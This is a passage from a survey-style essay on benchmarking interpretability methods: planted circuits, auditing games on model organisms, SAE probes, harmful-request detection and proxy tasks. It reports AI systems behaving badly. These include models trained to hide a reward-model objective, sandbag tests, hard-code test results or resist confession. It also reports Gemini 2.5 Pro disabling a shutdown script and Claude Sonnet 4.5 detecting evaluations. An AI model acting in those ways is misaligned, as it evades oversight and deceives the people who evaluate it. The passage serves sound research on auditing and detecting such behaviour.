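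Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs for harder tasks, such as sorting numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. But compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction, whereas trained models seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions. To make compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in overlapping directions.

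### Training a model to use a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) objected in *InterpBench* that this compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, so components that are entirely zero stay zero. A method tuned on such models may end up fitted to a property that ordinary models lack.

Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to do their tasks by means of known circuits. Tracr programs supplied 85 of the circuits, and the other is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. During training, a model incurs a penalty in three cases:

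- It gives the wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- The researchers replace the activation of a component in the circuit with its value on another input, and the answer doesn't change as the circuit predicts.
- They do the same to a component outside the circuit, and the answer changes.

An earlier training method lacked the penalty for components outside the circuit, so its models could pass every test of the circuit while other components did part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues added the penalty and trained their main models until, on the validation data, replacements inside the circuit always had the predicted effect and replacements outside it had no effect.

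The answer key for each model is a list of edges. Each method ranks all the edges and is scored by the AUROC of that ranking. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which patches edges and discards those with little effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on a small number of tasks had not shown which was better. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC, while plain attribution patching did poorly.

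That last result may come from the way Gupta and colleagues made the models. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the models followed their circuits perfectly. Plain attribution patching estimates an edge's effect from a single gradient, so small gradients can make the estimate inaccurate. The same method is close to the best on CMD for the ordinary models in MIB, so planting the answer may have changed how the methods rank.

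Gupta and colleagues also checked how closely their models resemble normally trained ones. On the letter-counting task, the weights in one feed-forward block had nearly the same distribution in both kinds of model. Both also lost accuracy in similar ways when the researchers removed the components that ACDC had rejected. Compiled models were less similar to normally trained ones on this test.

A planted circuit is the right answer for the kind of patching used in training, but perhaps not for other kinds. In another check, when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components in the circuit affected the model's answer, but when they used zeros, components outside it did too. They accept that this may mean the planted circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable test. Miller and colleagues had found the same ambiguity in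 a compiled model, where an edge looked essential or unnecessary depending on the replacement value.

### Recovering a circuit and reproducing a behaviour

Mueller and colleagues trained the planted model in MIB by the same procedure. The model has six layers with four attention heads each and does the IOI task with a simplified circuit. They also tested the same methods on IOI in GPT-2, where nobody knows the full circuit and the score is CMD, which measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's.

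| Method | Edges recovered in the planted model (AUROC, higher is better) | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs), edges | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients (activations), edges | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 |
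| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| With integrated gradients, nodes | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Exact patching ranks edges almost perfectly on GPT-2 but worse than chance on the planted model. Its AUROC of 0.28 there means that an edge from the circuit outranked an edge from outside it only 28% of the time, so reversing the ranking would have given 0.72. Running the method on too few examples, which Mueller and colleagues give as one reason for its uneven results, would normally pull a score towards 0.5, not far below it. Something more systematic probably pushed the circuit's edges down the ranking. For example, if the ranking puts the most helpful edges first, circuit edges that work against the right answer would end up at the bottom.

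This failure doesn't show that patching is a bad way to find circuits, since ACDC also patches edges and did well on InterpBench. The scores on the planted model are also fairly noisy. Random rankings should average 0.5, but three averaged 0.44, so chance could account for most of the gaps among the five methods that scored between 0.71 and 0.81.

The two columns also differ in the other direction. Information flow routes recovered the planted circuit as well as integrated gradients over the inputs did, but the circuits it found in GPT-2 were far less faithful than those found by integrated gradients. The models differ too much for this to show that faithfulness is a poor guide to the true circuit. The planted model has 64-dimensional activation vectors and learned one task in a prescribed way, while GPT-2 is far larger and learned IOI along with everything else it learned.

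The scores also measure different things. AUROC weights every edge in the circuit equally, while a circuit can score well on CMD by including the few most influential edges. Measuring CMD on the planted model too would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scores and how much from the models.

### Several explanations for one network

An answer key also assumes there is one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether the usual tests can single out one explanation of a network, a year before the resampling experiments that showed how unstable circuits can be.

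They started with a network that computes XOR, a logical function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to calculate it from simpler operations, such as:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two calculations always give the same answer but pass through different intermediate values. If both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the first calculation and 0 in the second. So it makes sense to ask which calculation a network performs.

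The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues were able to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of the 85 as logical operations that fit together, and found 45,543 readings in total, or about 536 per circuit on average.

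They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network, as MIB's causal variable track does. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match variables to neurons with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had such matches, so even a perfect score couldn't show which one the network used.

There are probably fewer meaningfully different circuits than the total, because adding one idle connection to a working circuit can make it count as another circuit. But the finding that two different algorithms pass the same test doesn't depend on how the circuits are counted.

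In further experiments with simple logical functions, the typical number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, at least up to four. Language models are much larger than these networks, which would suggest more explanations, but they also do far more tasks, which would suggest fewer, so we can't predict from these trends how many to expect. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

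So a method scored against an answer key could return a circuit that passes every available test and still lose points because it isn't the planted one. InterpBench reduces this risk by training models so that components outside the planted circuit don't affect the answer. A circuit that leaves out a planted component should therefore fail. But this applies only to whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so several accounts of what happens inside a component could still fit.

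Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the model. They mention a dispute about DAS. Critics argued that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, and defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still support prediction and control. In physics, too, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

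This reply is a good defence of MIB, which accepts any circuit that behaves like the model. It is less helpful to someone who has to predict what a model will do on untested inputs, because two algorithms that agree on every input tested so far may differ on others.

Another reply is to make the tests stricter, for instance by requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. Preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough, because that didn't single one out in these experiments either. Researchers could also use many different tests, as neuroscientists do, and put more trust in explanations that pass them all. The problem may also be less serious in large language models than in toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but they think anyone who believes it has to show why the problem would go away.

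### Auditing games

Planting a behaviour avoids part of this difficulty, because the right answer concerns what the model does. If researchers have trained a model to flatter its users, then "it flatters users" is a correct finding even if there are many ways to describe the mechanism. Researchers call a model trained to have a known behaviour a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories.

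In 2025, Marks and colleagues used such a model in an auditing game. They gave it the objective of getting high scores from the reward model that grades answers during training, and trained it to conceal this. Teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three of the four succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

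Games like these resemble real audits more closely than a ranking of edges does. But four teams and one model are too few to show which tools work best, and a team can't play the same game again once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built a larger set of models, AuditBench, which contains 56 versions of the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Four models share each behaviour, and they differ in how they learned it and how strongly they resist admitting it.

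The agent, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and has one additional tool. At the end of its investigation it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if a language-model judge finds the planted behaviour among them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
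| Text completion: the model continues text outside the chat format, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's messages, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model continues answers that someone else has begun, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
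| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Among those that do, activation oracles and a form of steering derived from confessions did best, each beating plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens, which translates activations in a middle layer into words, helped little.

The results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Success averaged 51.3% across tools on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and resisted confession more strongly. Tools that examine the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark with only the easiest group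 would have made interpretability look much more effective.

SAEs had one notable success, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the SAE and 14 with activation oracles. But this was one of twelve models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, so some of the SAE's gain may come from tuning.

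### What an audit score measures

AuditBench scores a tool and an agent together. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often revealed relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE revealed a latent for the input and output formats of competition problems. The agent didn't make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use text completion with its own prompts, it never did so.

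AuditBench's scores for tools are relevant to someone choosing one for an automated audit today, but they depend on the agent using the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents its results may matter less with more capable agents. If so, rerunning AuditBench with a better agent could change the ranking even if the tools and the 56 models stayed the same.

The scoring is also lenient, because nine wrong guesses are not penalised. An agent that always listed ten common faults of language models, including flattery, would succeed on some models without investigating them. Running the agent on an unmodified Llama and counting how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours would give a baseline for chance. The scoring can also be too harsh, because an agent gets no credit for correctly reporting a fault that the original Llama already had.

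### The Model Organism Lottery

AuditBench showed that the way a model learns a behaviour affects how easily an auditor can find it. But the four versions may also show the behaviour to different degrees, and a model that flatters users in every answer is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026).

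They made 61 models with seven training techniques, starting from two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. They chose three harmless behaviours and adjusted the training so that all the models with the same behaviour would show it about equally often. The table gives the rates for the main OLMo models, on prompts where the behaviour is relevant:

| Behaviour | Original model | Trained models |
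|---|---|---|
| States false facts about baking cakes | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Favours Italian food when discussing food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Mentions submarines when discussing the military | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

For Italian food, the match is looser than it looks, because the highest rate is more than one and a half times the lowest. It is still much better than no match. The models almost never showed the behaviours on unrelated prompts.

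Szablewski and colleagues then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. In the main tests, each method used the differences between a trained model's activations and those of the original model. For steering, they added the average difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. A language model that hadn't been given the behaviour predicted it from the answers, and another evaluated the prediction. For the two lenses, they converted the differences into probabilities over words and measured the share that fell on words related to the behaviour. They also tried SAEs, but left them out of the main results because they found too little valid signal.

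For most combinations of behaviour and method, some models were much easier to read than others. The ranking of training techniques by how readable their models were seldom carried over to another behaviour or to the other base model. The most consistent result was that models that learned the behaviour during their normal training, instead of in a separate stage afterwards, were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering.

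But for Italian food, those models weren't especially hard for the logit lens. This suggests that the choice of models could affect which method looks best. The study doesn't rank the methods directly, since it measures some by correct guesses and others by the probabilities assigned to a list of words.

Other choices had effects that were hard to predict. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing unrelated text into the training data lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and hardly changed it in four. Earlier work had found that such mixing makes a behaviour harder to read. When Szablewski and colleagues used a language model to regenerate the training data for the submarine behaviour, the models trained on it were generally harder to read, even though they mentioned submarines about as often.

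The order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the other differences weren't just noise from training. But Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake models, which were already hard to read, so their scores had little room to vary.

### Learning a behaviour from another model

Accuracy dropped most with distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 distilled models and again matched how often they showed the behaviour. Activation oracles averaged 16.3% accuracy on the distilled models, against 41.1% on the trained models they were distilled from. Their average accuracy fell for every behaviour and on both base models. The other three methods showed similar trends on the smaller selection of distilled models the team tested them on.

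Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the training texts for planted behaviours have an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the activations. A distilled model learns from another model's ordinary answers, so it may pick up the behaviour without those traces. If this is right, some earlier successes of interpretability on model organisms came from detecting traces of the training texts.

This doesn't make 16.3% a better estimate than 41.1% of how well activation oracles would work on a behaviour that arose naturally. Distilled models are harder to read, but not necessarily more realistic. Models that learned the behaviour during normal training are arguably more realistic, and they were also hard to read. But even for those models, Szablewski and colleagues changed only one stage of training, and a natural behaviour could come from any stage.

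The study has other limits. Models with a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a preference for Italian food may not be represented in the same way as an intention to deceive. The study covered only three behaviours, and the researchers tested all the distilled models with activation oracles alone. Methods also generally did worse without the original model for comparison, which an auditor may not have when the behaviour emerged gradually during training.

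Szablewski and colleagues give benchmark builders this advice:

- Include several behaviours, and produce each of them in several ways and on more than one base model.
- Don't treat the result on any single model as meaningful.
- Include distilled models as difficult cases and, where possible, models that learned the behaviour during normal training.
- Match how often the models show the behaviour, and report the rate.

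AuditBench already meets part of this. It has 14 behaviours in four versions each and includes a second set of models based on Qwen-3-14B. But its main results use one base model, and it doesn't match the behaviours for strength.

### What the known answer costs

Researchers can know much more about an artificial model than about a more realistic one. Nobody has yet produced a large, normally trained language model whose mechanism is fully known.

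| What researchers plant | What they know | What is artificial |
|---|---|---|
| A compiled program (Tracr) | Every variable and where the model stores it | All the weights, most of which are zero |
| A circuit (InterpBench) | Which heads and feed-forward blocks do the work | A tiny model with one task and very small gradients |
| A behaviour (AuditBench) | What the model does, but not how | A behaviour added to a finished model by narrow extra training |

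Gupta and colleagues argue that artificial models are still useful as a "worst-case analysis". They write that if a method can't recover the circuit in a tiny model with one task, it won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This is plausible if the tiny model is easier in every respect, but InterpBench's small gradients make its models harder for some methods to analyze. Plain attribution patching could fail there for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models, so a researcher needs to know why a method failed before rejecting it.

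Success is also hard to interpret, because planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this about AuditBench, citing evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. They don't know which of their training methods best imitates future models, so they recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. A tool that helps on all of these models is more likely to carry over than one that helps on only one kind, but all the planted models could still share a flaw that natural cases lack.

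A method's score on a planted behaviour depends on how researchers planted it, so a fixed collection of planted models is a weak reference point by itself. Such models looked like the nearest equivalent in interpretability to boiling water, which anyone can use to check a thermometer, but water at a given pressure boils at the same temperature however one heats it. Requirements such as matching the strength of a behaviour and varying how models acquire it are more likely to last than a fixed collection, because researchers can apply them again to new models.

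Interpretability methods could also be tested on behaviours that nobody planted. If a developer found an unwanted behaviour in an ordinary model and traced it to its cause in the training data, auditors who hadn't heard about it could try to find it with interpretability tools. There would probably be too few such cases to rank methods, and each would lose much of its value once the answer became public. They could still show whether the methods that do best on planted behaviours also do best on natural ones.

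## Is usefulness on practical tasks a more lasting standard?

Finding an unwanted behaviour in an ordinary model is useful whether or not anyone can explain how the model works. Some researchers want to judge interpretability methods mainly by whether they help with tasks that matter for their own sake. One such task is detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. People label requests as harmful or harmless, and a method does well if it separates the two. Another is predicting a model's errors, and researchers can check the predictions by running the model. Neither task requires researchers to know the true explanation of the model, or even to agree on what an explanation is.

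Any method can be scored on such a task, because the score depends only on the labels it produces. An SAE, a probe, an activation oracle and a plain written instruction can all label the same requests, and so could a method that nobody has invented yet. Some shortcuts that are faults in MIB are also acceptable here. In MIB, a featurizer that calculates the carry itself is scored as if it had found the carry in the model. A detector can compute for itself whether a request is harmful, because the task only requires it to label requests correctly.

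### SAEs as probes

The argument became stronger in 2025, when researchers tested SAEs on practical tasks and found that simpler methods usually did at least as well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes to answer 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They had reason to expect SAEs to help, because if latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need less data and be less affected by misleading details.

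For each question, they ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts and passed the activations at the last token through a published SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear classifier on those. Five baselines used the raw activations instead: a linear classifier, a linear classifier that first applies PCA, a method that copies the labels of the most similar training examples, a set of decision trees, and a small neural network.

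If researchers try several SAE probes on each dataset, one of them will sometimes come first by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether someone who already has the five baselines would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, she picks whichever method does best on the validation data and uses it on the test data. The benefit of adding SAE probes is

gain = T(best of B and S) − T(best of B)

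where B is the set of baselines, S is the set of SAE probes, "best" means best on the validation data, and T is the AUROC on the test data. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. She would choose the SAE probe, and the gain would be −0.02.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight average loss |
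| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped at random | No meaningful gain over the linear classifier |
| Unfamiliar test texts | Another language or altered names, for example (8 datasets) | Often worse than the linear classifier |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with the linear classifier. In one of the failures, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and the score fell to 0.64.

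Kantamneni and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that SAE probes did slightly better on one dataset. Those probes used each latent's highest value across the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token, and the share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to focus on. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

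SAEs did help to find errors in data. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent fired on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but were not. The linear classifier could find such errors too, but where the dataset's label differed from the majority label of three language models, the latent matched the majority label considerably more often than the classifier did.

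Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer architectures produced slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Developers had improved reconstruction over that period without clearly improving performance on this task. Kantamneni and colleagues tested only one use of SAEs, and they acknowledge that even latents that matched a model's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage.

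### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in an online post the same year. The two studies aren't independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda contributed to both. The team wanted a task that "can be described without making any reference to interpretability", and chose detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

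The task was difficult because some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training, and some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and misleading harmless requests of kinds that weren't in the training data.

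A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar examples, with an AUROC of 0.999. Single latents did much worse. Probes that used several latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of request but fell further behind on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information, since a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar examples than one trained on the original activations.

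It is hard to tell from this what is wrong with SAEs. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even perfect latents wouldn't help much. The SAEs may also have failed to learn the right concepts, or may represent misleading cues just as clearly as real ones. Telling these explanations apart would take tests made for SAEs, like those in SAEBench.

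The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. One of the best latents for separating the original training sets responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such cues from the data, which probably helped the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Because the linear probe scored 0.999, the task could show that SAEs were worse than a probe, but not that a newer method was noticeably better.

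Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They write that their own results wouldn't have been enough to justify this, since one failure may only mean that the task was a poor fit for SAEs. They were more concerned that several groups had looked for tasks on which SAEs beat good baselines and had found few. The evidence included AxBench's steering tests, although later work has weakened that result.

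### Proxy tasks

By December 2025 the team had extended this reasoning from SAEs to the whole field. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda and colleagues, recommends that researchers choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a "proxy task" that they can attempt on today's models and score objectively. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal. Nanda and colleagues think reconstruction error fails this test because nobody knows how low it has to be for an SAE to be useful.

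Their main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers made the tests more informative without understanding in any detail what was happening inside the model.

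The post also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

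A proxy task can also test how well researchers understand a model. For example, they can try to discover a hidden goal that others have trained into it, or predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop it from deceiving its user. Google DeepMind would judge attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks by what they make possible on such tasks. The post acknowledges that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law. A lie detector could do very well on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now", and still miss any model that lies without writing this.

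### Understanding as the aim

Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin summarised Nanda's view: the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead". Gao replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the reports of its death are exaggerated. He wants to understand fully how networks work, and argues that this would make it much easier to find out what is going on in a model. As evidence of progress, he points to circuits that are becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful. This is also a measure of progress, but it depends on faithfulness scores and the choices that go into them.

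Some critics object to asking for any practical benefit. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. If they had considered only plans that would produce benefits within ten years, they might have worked on something else. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. A third quoted the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms win acceptance by solving a few problems that practitioners regard as acute.

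Newton's example supports a narrower conclusion than the critic draws. Judging his mechanics by its use to engineers in 1687 would have been a mistake, but astronomers could already test it by using it to predict the motions of planets and comets. We can therefore score a theory before it has any practical use, as long as it makes predictions.

Another objection is that researchers may need guarantees, which *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests full understanding could provide. One example is certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. A detector that has caught every lie in a test doesn't provide this certainty, because the next lie may be of a new kind. But a guarantee is useful only if someone can obtain it, and Google DeepMind considers nearly complete reverse-engineering still far out of reach. *Assessing skeptical views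 of interpretability research* is more hopeful, arguing that people built neural networks themselves and that biologists aren't discouraged by systems that should be harder to understand.

This disagreement is partly about which research to bet on, so a benchmark can't settle it, but both sides need a way to notice when they are fooling themselves. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, proposes training AI assistants that specialise in interpretability, and its team was already collecting tasks to evaluate them.

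### Predicting which solutions are robust

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* is a competition on a practical task, predicting whether a model that solves a difficult mathematics problem would also solve slightly different versions of it. An entrant's program receives a problem, a model that answers it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. The program then predicts a label, which is 0 if the model fails on most of the changed versions and 1 otherwise. The score is the share of labels the program gets right.

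To produce the changed versions, mathematicians write the solution to each problem as a short computer program. For a problem about a triangle, the program calculates the answer from the side lengths, so the organisers can change the lengths and still know the correct answer. Other changes reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant facts or typing errors, or remove a premise so that no solution exists. In examples the organisers chose, rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%.

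The models come from AIMO 3, a contest that attracted more than 4,000 teams and tests AI systems on olympiad-level problems. The main track has no limit on model size. A second track uses models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, to help methods that take a lot of compute to train, such as SAEs. The organisers planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 private ones for testing, with at least eight models. Entries run on the organisers' servers without internet access, for up to an hour per problem.

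The competition's models are much closer to real use than the controlled settings in RAVEL, InterpBench and MIB, which the organisers criticise. In those settings, a method can recover a planted circuit or find a variable in simple arithmetic without showing that it could tell sound reasoning from a lucky shortcut on an olympiad problem. The drawback of the competition's realism is that nobody knows the mechanism behind any of its labels.

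They plan to publish the final leaderboard in December 2026 and have so far published results only for their own baselines, on a sample of the data. With one eight-billion-parameter model, a probe reached 58% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error, about 8 and 10 points, are too large to tell which baseline is better.

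The final test may not separate close competitors either. At an accuracy of 70% on 240 items, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 240) ≈ 0.03

so the 95% margin is about 6 percentage points. In practice it is probably larger, because the 240 items come from only 30 problems, and one unusual problem affects the labels for all eight models. The organisers intend to report confidence intervals and to compare entries item by item, which will help.

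A winning entry might also have little to do with interpretability. The rules allow teams to use weights, activations, word probabilities or "any other black-box statistics". They seem to permit a method that rewords the problem, runs the model again and checks whether the answer changes. The organisers expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem usually won't be enough to judge its robustness, but they call this an assumption and say that a result showing otherwise would also be valuable.

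### Three scientific criteria

Predicting robustness is one example of a more general test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposed in May 2026 that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that some experiment could prove wrong. A reproducible claim holds up when researchers repeat the analysis or change the inputs somewhat. A predictive claim specifies what the model will do in untested conditions.

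The paper illustrates these with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that causes the masculine form might represent doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might represent men, in which case it may not be. Both accounts fit all the training data, but they make different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, so only an input unlike the training data can show which is right.

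| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models base their predictions on concepts that experts named in advance, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the diagnosis improves, which makes claims about these models easy to falsify. SAEs fail on reproducibility because the concepts they find depend on their training data.

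These verdicts are judgements, and some criteria are easier to turn into scores than others. Reproducibility is the easiest, since one can repeat an analysis and measure how much the results overlap, as Méloux and colleagues did for circuits. But the score would need a control, such as a model with random weights, because a saliency map that never changed would get a perfect score.

For prediction, one could ask people or AI agents to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation:

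gain = (A_E − A_0) / (1 − A_0)

Here A_E is their accuracy with the explanation and A_0 their accuracy without it. If these are 90% and 80%, the explanation removes half of their errors. The result would depend on who makes the predictions, much as AuditBench's scores depend on its agent.

Falsifiability is harder to measure by itself, because vague claims can avoid the risk of refutation that precise claims take. One solution is to require probabilities and score each claim by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose one claim gives a 90% chance that amplifying a certain latent will make the model write "school", and divides the remaining 10% equally among nine other words. A vaguer claim gives all ten words an equal chance, so it scores ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 whichever of them the model writes. The precise claim scores better than that if the model writes "school"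 (ln 0.9 ≈ −0.1) and worse if it writes one of the other words (about −4.5).

Falsifiability could also be a requirement that an explanation must meet before it is scored. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes it part of the definition of the field, so a claim that no experiment could refute wouldn't count as an explanation. The description "mentions of living rooms" would qualify, since it implies that the latent should respond to the French phrase too. It would then lose points because the latent doesn't respond to that phrase.

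All these scores apply to individual claims. A rating for a whole family of methods, like those in the table, would have to average over many claims, and the result would depend on which claims someone chose to test.

### Solving a task without insight

A linear probe can flag almost every harmful request without revealing what the model treats as harmful or why. If a benchmark rewards only detection, researchers could steadily improve their scores without understanding models any better. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* and other critical posts raise the concern that a downstream score may replace the understanding it was supposed to track.

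This doesn't matter to someone who only has to block harmful requests. For other purposes, benchmark builders can choose tasks that are hard to do without some insight, such as finding a hidden goal, and can include baselines that don't look inside the model. If reading the model's written reasoning works as well as an SAE, success on the task is no evidence for the SAE. Researchers can still learn about the model from such a task. In the shutdown case, they found out why Gemini resisted and confirmed it by changing the prompt, but their success isn't evidence for or against methods for studying activations.

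### Baselines that improve

Prompting depends on how well a model follows instructions, so it may improve with each new model while an interpretability method stays the same. Suppose the interpretability method detects 80% of cases of some fault, while prompting detects 60% this year and 85% next year. The method goes from 20 points ahead to 5 points behind without getting any worse.

This is the right conclusion for someone choosing a tool, because the method has become less useful, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether interpretability has advanced. A benchmark can serve both people by reporting the method's score and the baseline's separately and by keeping the older model available for comparison.

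Baselines don't always improve, either. Ordinary behavioural tests became less informative about Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become better at recognising them, which gave steering a use it might not have had with a weaker model. The SAE probes' falling share of wins showed that the effort researchers put into a baseline also matters.

### Tasks that lose their importance

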